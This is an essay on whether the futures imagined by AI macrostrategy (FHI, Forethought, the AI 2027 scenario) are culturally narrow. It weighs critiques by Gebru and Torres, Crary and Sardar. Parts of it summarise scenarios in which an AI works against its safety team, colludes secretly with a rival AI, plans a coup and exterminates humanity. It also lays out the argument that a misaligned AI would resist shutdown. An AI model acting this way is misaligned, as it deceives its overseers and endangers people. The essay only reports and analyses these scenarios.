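# Cultural narrowness in the futures imagined by AI macrostrategy

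## What AI macrostrategy is and which futures it describes

AI macrostrategy is the study of the largest choices about advanced artificial intelligence and how they would affect the long-term future. Its researchers ask, for example, how quickly companies and governments should build more capable systems, who should control them, what rights digital minds should have, and how people should share the resources of space. They often discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can do, and superintelligence, which is AI that is much better than the best human at every mental task.

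Most of the field's leading ideas came from a few small groups in Britain and the United States. It is unclear whether people from other cultures would see the futures these groups describe as good, and hard to tell without first knowing what those futures contain.

### From Oxford to the AI Futures Project

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, with enough money from the donor James Martin to pay a few people for three years. He wanted researchers who would work in areas that had no clear method yet. One of the first was Anders Sandberg. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Bostrom knew him as a fellow member of the Extropians. The Extropians were an online community of transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind.

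The institute turned to AI gradually. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, recalls that it spent much of its first years on the ethics of human enhancement. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. By then the institute had hired technical AI safety researchers and made AI one of its main subjects.

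The Future of Humanity Institute's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page describes this work as a search for "crucial considerations", facts or arguments important enough to change what one should do about everything else. Much of the work concerned existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. People disagree about what would count as such a loss. The page also lists population ethics, game theory and the question of why nobody has found extraterrestrial life.

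By the end, the Future of Humanity Institute had poor relations with its university. The Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020, then decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The institute closed on 16 April 2024, and its former members continued to work on the same questions elsewhere.

Forethought, which started in mid-2024, calls itself an AI macrostrategy research group and names FHI as an inspiration. Its founders are Max Dalton, Tom Davidson, Amrit Sidhu-Brar and the philosopher William MacAskill. It intends to stay small, to hire from "the handful of people" with the best records on such questions, and to write mainly for specialists in think tanks, companies and government. Two wealthy donors funded it at launch. Some of its research is on how to prepare for the upheavals that very fast technological change would bring, such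 as new weapons and automated armies, and some is on what a really good future would require. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much effort as making survival more likely. He declines to say what the best future looks like and proposes aiming for "viatopia", a state in which society is well placed to reach a very good future but has not chosen which one. Viatopia might take the form of a "long reflection" before any irreversible choice.

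The AI Futures Project, a donation-funded American group, does more forecasting than philosophy. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on scenario planning at OpenAI, then left and called for more openness from AI companies. The group's best-known work is a month-by-month story about the next few years.

### The chain of reasoning

Strategists in this tradition tend to begin with the claim that AI may soon exceed human abilities as it takes over AI research and speeds it up. The AI Futures Project measures this speedup with a "progress multiplier". The multiplier is 1.5 if a company with AI help makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would have made in a week and a half without it. Better algorithms produce AIs that are better at research, and these find still better algorithms, so the multiplier rises. Computing power does not speed up in the same way, and algorithms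 account for about half of AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress only about five times faster.

The next claim is that the transition may determine the long-term future. Extinction would do this, as would a takeover by AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. A person who commanded loyal superintelligent systems could also do it. Dictators have always depended on soldiers, officials and police who might refuse an order, but this person could replace them all with AI systems and have those systems build equally loyal successors. The outcome might be value lock-in, in which one set of values permanently governs the future.

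Strategists conclude from these two claims that a few decisions made in the next several years matter enormously. Many add a moral premise, longtermism, which is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument for it is that future people count, there may be vastly more of them than there are people alive today, and present actions can make their lives better or worse. Longtermism greatly raises the stakes, but the conclusion does not depend on it, because a catastrophe in 2030 would kill people who are already alive. MacAskill points out that one also does not have to believe that only consequences matter morally, or to think in trillions of years.

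Several steps in this chain could fail. AI research may be harder to automate than coding, or societies may stay changeable after superintelligence arrives. MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to trying to improve the futures in which humanity survives is that it is unclear how much anyone can do about them now.

### "AI 2027": who decides and who looks on

*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, follows this whole chain. Kokotajlo wrote it with the forecasters Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it in readable prose. The team started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and tested the answers in about 25 tabletop exercises. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read it, including the American vice president, JD Vance.

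The story is about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In early 2027 OpenBrain automates its own programming, and China steals one of its models. By September a system called Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. It is also misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend, and OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that it is working against them. Someone leaks the team's memo to the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials then votes 6–4 to carry on in one version of the story and 6–4 to slow down in the other.

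That vote gives a fair idea of who acts in *AI 2027*. The human decision-makers are OpenBrain's executives and researchers, the American president and officials, and the leaders of the Chinese Communist Party. AI systems later join them and eventually do most of the negotiating. Congress issues subpoenas, and the American public's anger helps produce the vote for a slowdown.

Other countries mostly react. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see new models before release, but OpenBrain interprets "release" narrowly and does not tell the British government about them. America gives its closest intelligence partners limited access to one model, chiefly as a favour to allies it may need in a conflict. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join the demand. Russia tries to steal a model and fails. Taiwan matters because the chips come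 from there and because China might blockade or invade it. Countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East look on nervously, aware of what the AI Futures Project calls "their growing irrelevance in global affairs". People in poor countries reappear after the crisis, when a basic income and foreign aid end their poverty.

In the slowdown version, the committee runs into the question of whose interests its AI should serve: "Who is 'everyone'? All humans, or just Americans?" Its members mostly avoid answering because they have more pressing concerns.

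The forecasters present *AI 2027* as a prediction, so it would be unfair to read all this as their idea of how the world should be run. Their choice of actors follows from where the computing power is. In the scenario's August 2027, American companies hold 70% of the world total and China 10%. A forecaster can expect African governments to have no say and still think that a disgrace, and the passage about the committee even reads as satire. But a forecast also directs attention, and a reader who finishes this one will have thought a lot about what Washington and Beijing might want from superintelligence and very little about what anyone in Lagos or Jakarta might want.

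### What the endings count as success

In the version where the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. The American and Chinese systems secretly make a deal, the people they work for celebrate what looks like a peace treaty, and robot factories spread across the land and parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors. Machines then spread through the solar system. The AI Futures Project writes that civilisation has a "glorious future ahead of it", but that humans will not be part of it.

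In the slowdown version, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and returns to models that reason in plain English, which people can check. Researchers use these models to build a series of safer systems, and a superintelligence that obeys the committee arrives in April 2028. It makes a deal with China's misaligned AI, which accepts a share of the resources of space. New cures are found for diseases, fusion power works, poverty disappears and a few people become extremely rich. Protests in China lead to a bloodless coup, which the AIs had planned for years, and then to elections. Countries join a world government that is called the United Nations but controlled by the United States. People settle the solar system and prepare to travel beyond it.

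The two endings share an explosively growing robot economy, cures for most diseases, an end to poverty, a generous basic income and expansion into space. They differ in whether humans survive and which humans, if any, are in charge. Other ways of living appear in the happier ending, where some people turn to religion or to "hippie-style anti-consumerist ideas", but only as private ways of coping with a world whose direction others have decided.

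Descriptions of that ending differ in how happy they make it sound. In its short summary, the AI Futures Project writes that the committee thankfully rules, on the whole, to the world's benefit. The longer text leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power, and Rodriguez and Cox class the outcome as an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo and colleagues call the ending their best guess at how humanity might muddle through. They say they would not aim for it, and add that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar.

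A second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), is better evidence of their values because it describes what they would aim for. In it, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives only in 2040. During the cautious decade before then, researchers solve alignment, power over the technology spreads widely and the process stays reversible. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the deal include all major world powers. So more countries take part and far more people share control, but economic output still roughly doubles every year and the plan still leads to superintelligence.

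### The forecasts of November 2026

Strategists call the question urgent because of when they expect AGI to arrive, and their forecasts have moved both later and earlier. When *AI 2027* appeared, its writers considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that timelines had shortened only slightly more.

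METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, then released a report. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had improved on a combined index of tests about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions about how hard the tests were, the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up.

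In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI is now progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate (four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). That puts the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure. In August even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of such a speed-up by November.

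All the forecasters now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless the industry deliberately slows down. By this they mean a system so good that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman researcher soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

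Much of this rests on one study of one company. METR itself describes the 80% as a guess, and the public version of the report omits the evidence for ruling out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly and warn of possible errors, but their conclusion does not depend on a single method. Simple extrapolations, several of which assume no further acceleration from automation, give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Recent experience gives little support for adding a few years to be safe. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all expected too little progress, while company leaders had expected slightly too much.

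Lifland and colleagues therefore want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. If their dates are right, the people who settle its terms may have about a year to do so, and will probably have to rely on ideas they already hold.

### Three assumptions

Some of those ideas, including one about progress, are rarely argued for directly. In *AI 2027*, an AI system estimates that it could advance civilisation "by decades in a year or two", as if all societies followed the same path and their technology showed how far along it they were. The forecasts use the same kind of scale for AI research, where it is easier to define.

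The futures described in AI macrostrategy also reflect assumptions about agency, including who or what shapes history and how humans and machines relate to each other. Strategists mostly picture a small number of decision-makers choosing between very different futures, and AI as something that people either control or lose control of.

AI macrostrategists assume that they can rank whole futures by how much value they contain, and that the best futures contain vastly more than the present does. MacAskill, for instance, expresses a future's value as a percentage of the best that humanity could feasibly achieve.

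All three might be common to most of humanity, or particular to the places where the field developed. Psychologists call such places WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic). Most participants in psychological research come from these societies.

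## What it means to call an imagined future culturally narrow

Critics who call the futures imagined in AI macrostrategy culturally narrow often mean different things. Some object to who wrote about these futures, others to what the writers assume or leave out, and others to how a popular picture of the future can make alternatives hard to imagine. Any of these complaints can be correct even if the others are not.

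### Four kinds of narrowness

Narrowness of origin is the easiest kind to show, because so few groups developed the field's main ideas. Some of their supporters think the membership is a problem. *Noticing the skulls, longtermism edition*, an insider's reply to the movement's critics, calls the comparison of transhumanism with eugenics farcical but admits that the movement has a gender and racial imbalance.

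Narrow content concerns what an imagined future assumes. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) finds that Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk counts a failure to reach technological maturity as a catastrophe. On Grba's reading, the definition puts a fair and sustainable society that never makes another major technological advance in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. A close reading can show that a writer assumes this, but showing that people elsewhere think differently takes surveys or knowledge of other traditions.

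Narrow coverage concerns what a set of futures leaves out. Every scenario leaves out nearly everything, so an omission is a fault only if it keeps the scenario from serving its purpose. A forecast of who will hold power in 2027 can reasonably include little about Lagos, but a list of futures worth aiming for would be harder to defend if it included nothing from there.

The narrowing effect is a change in the futures that readers can imagine. Some futures scholars speak of a "colonized future" when an image made by outsiders crowds out a people's own images. Showing this would require studying the people affected, perhaps by asking them to describe possible futures before and after they read something like *AI 2027*.

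A future can be narrow in origin without being narrow in content, or the reverse. Forecasters in Nairobi could write a scenario with the same assumptions as *AI 2027*, which would change the origin but not the content. MacAskill developed much of his thinking at Oxford, but he means viatopia to leave many futures open. The remedies also differ. Hiring more widely would help with narrow origin, but it might change little else if the new colleagues have read the same books and depend on the same donors.

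### An argument in three premises

The most serious version of the complaint combines content with a claim about authority:

1. Macrostrategists need certain assumptions about progress, agency and good outcomes to reach their advice.
2. Many of the world's people do not share those assumptions.
3. Macrostrategists claim to speak for humanity.

If all three are true, macrostrategists claim an authority they do not have. Someone with an unusual assumption should therefore argue for it openly and not present it as common ground. The assumption may still be true, just as opponents of slavery were right when they were a small minority in most places.

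Macrostrategists claim to speak for humanity in two senses, sometimes in the same paragraph. The first is the sense in which an epidemiologist does when she warns of a pandemic, which concerns everyone's future whether or not they share her values. The second is to describe which future would fulfil humanity's potential. This claims more, because people might want to fulfil that potential differently or might not think humanity has a single potential at all.

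The argument also works only if the advice depends on the assumption that people reject. Critics sometimes attribute one writer's unpopular belief to the whole field. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) describes "cyberlibertarians and longtermists" as rejecting democratic regulation of markets and technologies. That description fits the investor Marc Andreessen well, but not Lifland and colleagues, who want an industry-wide pause and an international agreement.

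### Gebru and Torres on eugenics

The best-known criticism of the field's origins is a 2024 paper by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon. Cosmists, like Extropians, want to settle space and create new kinds of minds. Rationalists try to improve how people reason, and effective altruists look for the most effective ways to help others.

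Gebru runs the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). On DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* page, she and Torres write that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI are "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarises the history they give. The first eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. A second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it possible in theory to alter people within one generation. Gebru and Torres connect the two waves through transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists first developed, and argue that the other six movements are closely tied to it. They add that the seven have many members in common and share hopes of utopia, fears of apocalypse, discriminatory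 attitudes, and the support of several billionaires.

Even if this history is right, concluding from it that longtermism is false would be a genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a belief by where it came from. *Against TESCREALISM* argues that, by the same reasoning, anyone whose great-great-grandfather was a eugenicist would be a eugenicist. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell (2023) complains of "guilt by association" and notes that Hitler's vegetarianism is no reason to torture animals. If a narrow ancestry discredited a view, it would also discredit Gebru and Torres's, since *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* traces their way of talking about utopian movements to Christian theological disputes of the early and middle twentieth century.

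Gebru and Torres argue from present attitudes as well as ancestry. They write that discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among people building AGI, and they support this with quotations from prominent figures and examples of enthusiasm for IQ and for the work of Charles Murray, whom they associate with scientific racism. This is better evidence about some of the people involved than about whether their arguments are sound. Jaiswal also reports a safety argument from Gebru and Torres that does not depend on ancestry. They think nobody can design proper tests for a system meant to do everything, so engineers should build systems with well-defined uses.

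The origins of an assumption matter when people treat agreement about it as evidence. If twenty researchers find an assumption obvious but all learned from the same people, their agreement is much weaker evidence than twenty independent opinions. The writer Ozy Brennan, arguing against Torres in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, gives a good example of opponents who share assumptions. Andreessen wants to build AI as fast as possible, while the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wants to stop because he expects it to kill everyone. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will become very strange very soon, that AI will do much to determine it, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, because a medieval peasant would first notice that both parties believe in voting.

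Brennan denies that this makes them followers of one ideology. Many effective altruists worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan does agree that people who did not spend their teenage years reading science fiction should have more say in shaping the future.

### Crary on the point of view of the universe

The philosopher Alice Crary, in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, is at least as hostile as Gebru and Torres, but she mainly criticizes longtermism's narrow content. She finds it troubling that a group of white men at an elite university invented longtermism, though she writes that her objections are "not at base about" this.

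Crary's argument starts from "the point of view of the universe", the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's phrase for a standpoint belonging to no one in particular. Longtermists assume that they can recognise wellbeing from this standpoint, and so can compare a life in Oxford with one in Malawi, or in a million years' time, and add them all up. Crary replies that some wrongs cannot be seen from there. To understand what has happened to an Indigenous people, one has to know who took the land, how, and which institutions still keep things that way. Anyone who sets such knowledge aside will miss injustice and the movements that fight it. She concludes that longtermists' sums about future people are empty, and that the puzzles of population ethics (the study of how to compare futures with different numbers of people) come from a bad method.

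Chappell answers that Crary and her co-editors never explain why nobody can estimate the harms of racism, when people are willing to estimate the harm of human extinction. The estimates would be rough, but anyone who thinks activism is worth the effort must already have some idea of its likely results. Chappell thinks effective altruists should change institutions if the evidence favours that over buying malaria nets, and asks why Crary would prefer to change them if it does not.

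This is a good answer to the complaint that effective altruists ignore whatever is hard to measure, but a weaker one to Crary, who doubts that an injustice is a quantity at all. She also overstates her case, since a person can learn the history of a land seizure and still ask how many people it harmed.

Chappell's cultural assumptions show more clearly in a side remark than in anything in his biography. Discussing whether a charity should educate 100 children in South Sudan or 1,000 in Bangladesh for the same money, he writes that "it is surely individuals, not groups, that ultimately matter". Many people would agree. Others think that a people, a lineage or a community can suffer a loss greater than the sum of its members' losses, and they would want Chappell to argue for his claim rather than assert it with "surely".

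Some longtermists concede part of the criticism. Haydn Belfield, in *Response to Phil Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*, accepts many of Torres's objections to Bostrom but thinks newer versions of longtermism by Toby Ord, Hilary Greaves and MacAskill avoid them. So a critic has to say whose longtermism is narrow, and a defender can answer an objection to Bostrom by quoting MacAskill only if the rest of the field has also abandoned the views being criticized.

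### Shared visions and their effect on imagination

Scholars of science and technology have a theory about how narrowing might happen. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in 2009 in a comparison of nuclear power in the United States, where the government promoted "Atoms for Peace", and South Korea, where it was part of a story about national development. In 2015 Jasanoff defined such imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people expect science and technology to bring about. According to the theory, once such a vision is well established, people stop noticing its assumptions and seldom argue against the alternatives, which just seem out of date.

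A vision is an imaginary only if it is widely accepted and backed by institutions, so a scenario by five people doesn't become one just because many have read it. The visions of AI companies are better candidates. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman of OpenAI (about 1,000 words) and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei of Anthropic (about 10,000 words), and finds four rhetorical moves in both.

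- **Self-exemption:** the author disowns the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei dislikes it when AI leaders talk as if they were leading their people to salvation. He goes on to predict cures for most diseases, a doubled human lifespan and an "eternal 1991" in which liberal democracy has won for good.
- **Teleological naturalization:** the author presents the choices of companies and investors as the next stage of history. Altman goes from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age. Amodei writes that democracy and Enlightenment values are where "humanity was already headed".
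- **Qualified acknowledgment:** the author admits a risk and then explains why the optimistic picture still holds. Altman answers worries about jobs by observing that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability:** the author describes a future that people can reach only with the help of companies like his own, while leaving out investors, revenue and competitors. The word "we" sometimes means humanity and sometimes the company.

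The two companies compete and have different reputations, so Barkett thinks the resemblance comes partly from the position they share. That may be so, but two essays are a small sample, and Barkett allows that imitation or common commercial pressures may explain some of the resemblance. It is also hard to see what Amodei could have written to escape the charge of self-exemption. Barkett's test is whether an expression of doubt limits the claims that follow. Amodei discusses five things that would slow even a very intelligent system, including the speed of physical experiments and the need for data. This looks like a limit, but Barkett treats it mostly as a way of making the predictions seem carefully worked out.

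The evidence for narrow coverage is better. Both essays present people in poor countries as beneficiaries. Amodei hopes that sub-Saharan Africa could reach China's current income per person within a decade, but in his essay no one from the region helps decide what AI is for. The happier ending of *AI 2027* treats poor countries the same way. Barkett did not study whether the essays had a narrowing effect on readers, and describes them as attempts to establish an imaginary, which may or may not have succeeded.

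People who are neither enthusiasts nor doomsayers also write like this. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares one text from each of three camps. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded, expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity and wants an international "off switch". Andreessen's manifesto promises abundance if governments leave markets alone. DAIR wants researchers to work with marginalised communities and to refuse to build harmful systems. Their remedies differ, but Oldenburg and Papyshev find that each treats the future as fixed unless people adopt its remedy.

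This finding is weaker than it sounds, because warning that a dam will burst unless someone repairs it is not fatalism. Still, all three texts present one main danger and one way out, and a reader of any of them might not think of a fourth possibility. DAIR does this too, which suggests that a critic of narrow futures can also write narrowly.

Oldenburg and Papyshev also cite research by Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach on the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments describe AI as inevitable and disruptive, although they want different things from it. The sense of inevitability is therefore not just American. But governments don't necessarily share their citizens' views, and all four may have picked up the idea from the same companies. Oldenburg and Papyshev say it is unclear how such ideas reach policymakers.

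### Sen's objection to cultural blocks

Sorting assumptions into Western ones and others is a mistake, for reasons the economist Amartya Sen gave in a 1997 lecture, *Human Rights and Asian Values*. Several Asian leaders, among them Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore, had said that Asians value order and discipline more than freedom. Sen replied that about 60% of the world's people live in Asia and that no set of values separates them all from everyone else. The Indian emperor Ashoka asked his subjects to tolerate one another's beliefs in the third century BC. Another Indian emperor, Akbar, defended religious freedom in the 1590s, while the Inquisition was still persecuting heretics in Europe.

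The West was no more uniform. Sen pointed out that Plato and Augustine cared about order as much as Confucius did, and that Aristotle's defence of freedom did not extend to women or slaves. The belief that everyone is entitled to liberty is fairly recent in Europe as well. People who call it a Western value are projecting a modern belief onto the past, and they may also be helping governments that want their citizens to think of it as foreign.

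Sen's objection applies to both sides of the argument about AI. Amodei may be wrong that humanity was always heading towards democracy, but a critic who replies that democracy is simply Western makes the same kind of mistake. Crary and Chappell both work at American universities, yet they disagree about the foundations of ethics. A survey of Japanese adults or an argument by a particular Buddhist philosopher can be useful evidence, but a claim such as "Asians value harmony" is too vague to be.

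### Three questions, tried on two claims

To find out whether an assumption makes macrostrategy culturally narrow in a way that matters, one can ask:

- Does the argument need the assumption?
- Do people share it, both across cultures and within them?
- Does the advice change without it?

An assumption is most troubling when the argument depends on it, many people reject it, and the advice would change without it. The last condition is worth checking separately because people often reach the same advice through other arguments.

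The usual argument that AI systems may escape control starts from the possibility that a company will build a misaligned system. Whatever a system's goal is, it will usually have a better chance of achieving it if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A capable enough system might therefore resist correction.

Grba objects that writers on this subject treat human interests as universal and free of conflict. Some do, but the argument does not depend on that assumption, because an AI that ignored everybody's wishes would be a problem even for people who disagree about everything else. Grba also sees no reason why a program would adopt domination as its purpose, but an AI might take power only as a means to some other purpose. Nor does the argument depend on any view about progress, space or the value of future generations.

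The belief is mainly a prediction about machines, so whether people share it matters less than it would for a value, and a poll cannot show whether it is correct. People differ about what kind of relationship with AI they want, and "control" may be the wrong word for what some of them have in mind, but someone who hopes for a partnership with AI would have as much reason to fear Agent-4 as anyone else.

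The advice hardly depends on longtermism. Chappell cites work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who argue that preventing global catastrophes is probably worth the cost even counting only the interests of people alive today. The case for longtermism depends more on the danger from AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that many longtermists consider AI the leading existential risk of this century, so doubts about that danger would weaken their case and make work on poverty, health or climate change look relatively better.

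The claim that extinction would forfeit our cosmic potential depends on three further assumptions: that humanity as a whole has a potential, that much of it lies beyond Earth, and that it is a loss if good lives that could have existed never do.

Philosophers with very similar educations disagree about whether adding happy people to the world is good in itself. Some think it is neither good nor bad. Crary thinks the question makes no sense in the abstract. Chappell finds this neutrality abhorrent because it implies that a utopia would be no better than a lifeless rock. He thinks we have strong reasons to care about people who already exist and weaker reasons to bring more good lives into being, and that the weaker reasons add up when the numbers are large. The numbers could become very large without anyone leaving Earth, so Chappell can regard extinction as a terrible loss and have no opinion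 about space. Disagreement among English-speaking philosophers shows that macrostrategists cannot take the belief in a cosmic potential for granted even among their colleagues, though it does not show that the belief is peculiar to one culture.

Without a belief in humanity's cosmic potential, almost everyone would still want to prevent extinction, if only because it would kill everyone now alive, but other advice would change. Crary quotes Ord's judgement that thirteen degrees of warming would be a calamity of unprecedented scale but not an existential catastrophe. Someone concerned mainly with the cosmic future has a reason to rank that disaster far below extinction, even if it killed billions, while someone who counts deaths and suffering in this century would rank the two much closer together. Brennan replies that longtermists and their critics mostly disagree about facts, and that even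 Ord's estimate of a one in a thousand chance of extinction from climate change would justify drastic measures if larger risks did not exist. Disagreements about budgets may be mostly factual, but agreeing on the facts would not settle whether to prevent the society Grba describes, which is fair and sustainable but never makes another major technological advance. On Bostrom's definition, strategists should try to prevent it, while a person who never believed in a cosmic potential might want to live there.

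## How critical futures studies examines images of the future

Futures studies is the academic study of how people imagine, predict and plan for the future. Some practitioners forecast trends, and others compare the futures that different groups imagine. Critical futures studies, a branch of the field, examines whose assumptions and interests an image of the future reflects. The political scientist Sohail Inayatullah writes in *Futures Studies* (2013) that its practitioners ask who benefits if a particular future comes about.

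In 1993 the British-Pakistani writer Ziauddin Sardar asked that question about his own field, futures studies. Like AI macrostrategy today, it was a young field in which a small, mostly Western group wrote about everyone's future.

### How a field chooses its authorities

Sardar (1993) writes in *Colonising the future* that from the end of the Second World War until the 1960s, people studied the future mainly for Cold War military and intelligence purposes. They tried to predict where trouble would break out and which newly independent countries might turn to socialism, and they drew up plans for the "development" of those countries. Environmental worries then brought independent writers and activists into the field. In the 1970s, the rise of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC and the revolution in Iran alarmed Western companies and governments, which began funding their own futures research.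 By the 1980s, Sardar thinks, most of this research served to preserve Western control over other countries.

He gives little evidence for these motives, but he has better evidence about how a field chooses its authorities. Scholars gain a reputation when other scholars cite them. Citations also mark out the field, because analysts treat works that are often cited together as belonging to one subject. Editors compile bibliographies from the works they know, textbook writers pick from the bibliographies, teachers pick from the textbooks, and students cite what they have read, so the process can leave out foreigners even if nobody dislikes them.

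Sardar checked several of the field's bibliographies. The main one, *Future Survey*, covered only works in English, and its editor admitted that most were by Americans and about American concerns. UNESCO meant its guide, *Future Scan*, for the whole world, but Sardar found only one entry by a non-Western writer in the four bibliographies in its first issue. Edward Cornish's 1977 textbook ended with 119 recommended works, none by a non-Western writer.

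His most striking example is *What Futurists Believe*, a 1989 study by Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt. They showed ten business subscribers a list of 125 futurists and looked above all for people whose ideas were relevant to corporations. They ended up with 17 white men, most of them American, with an average age of 58. Coates and Jarratt explained that they had left out non-Westerners because American futurists knew less about them. This reasoning is circular, because studies like theirs were one way American futurists found out whom to read.

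Sardar expected the same textbooks and experts to reach poorer countries, as those of development economists had done. He concluded that futures studies was becoming a tool for "the colonization of the last frontier", the future of non-Western peoples. The lists are good evidence of narrow coverage, but he gives much less evidence that the field was changing what people elsewhere could imagine. For example, he says that Malaysia's Vision 2020 and similar national plans took their priorities from an American government report, *Global 2000*, but the only source he cites for this is the report itself.

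AI macrostrategy is small enough that authority could build up in the same way. Forethought hires people for their track records, which depend partly on who has noticed their work. Counting the authors on the field's reading lists, as Sardar did for his own field, would be an easy way to find out how far this has gone.

### The Columbus affliction and the More syndrome

Sardar uses the term "Columbus affliction" for a fault he sees in the way Western futurists treat other cultures. Columbus sailed from a Europe in crisis in search of new worlds to exploit, and Sardar thinks many futurists, especially those who work for business, are also looking for new territory to conquer. He mentions technocrats who responded to pollution and overpopulation by proposing to colonise the Moon or Mars. He later made a similar argument about the internet. According to Inayatullah and Gail Boxwell's introduction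 to his *Islam, Postmodernism and Other Futures* (2003), he compared enthusiasm for cyberspace with the myth of the American frontier and the practices of the East India Company.

The settlement of the solar system in the happier ending of *AI 2027* resembles Columbus's voyages, but those were a disaster mainly for the people who already lived where he landed, and as far as anyone knows, nobody lives on Mars. Criticism of space settlement therefore has to be about something else, such as a habit of responding to trouble at home with expansion, or who gets to claim what lies beyond Earth. Macrostrategists do discuss how to divide the resources of space, though someone who shares Sardar's suspicion would want to know who takes part in that discussion.

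The "More syndrome" is named after Thomas More, whose *Utopia* (1516) used reports of real people in the New World as material for a story about what was wrong with Europe. In Sardar's view, futurists who look for wisdom in Eastern traditions do the same. They take ideas out of a living tradition, fit them into a secular Western outlook and present the result as a new vision, sometimes to the people whose ideas they took. He finds it absurd that Buddhist countries should need the British economist E. F. Schumacher to teach them Buddhist economics.

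Sardar's longest example is the physicist Fritjof Capra, who thought modern physics and Indian mysticism described reality in similar ways. Sardar relies here on the Indian writer Claude Alvares, who objected that Capra had no grounds for fitting a mystic's experience into the four dimensions of Einstein's space-time, and that if physicists changed their theory, Indian metaphysics would look as outdated as the old one. This objection is strong, but Alvares went on to say that non-Western cultures do not allow the mind to be the main source of knowledge, which is the kind of generalisation Sen warned against. The Muslim philosopher Ibn Rushd, who died in 1198, wrote a famous defence of philosophy against al-Ghazali's attack, and Inayatullah and Boxwell name that debate as part of the tradition in which Sardar writes.

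The two charges put Western futurists in a difficult position, because they can be faulted both for ignoring other traditions and for using them. Sardar's complaint about the Australian futurist Richard Slaughter suggests a way out. Slaughter had written a study guide that described a future "wisdom culture" but cited no non-Western writers. Sardar asked why he had not considered the Aboriginal Australians, who were struggling to keep such a culture alive in the country where he worked, and whether they had a role in its future. So a futurist who borrows an idea should at least name its source and treat the people who hold it as having a say.

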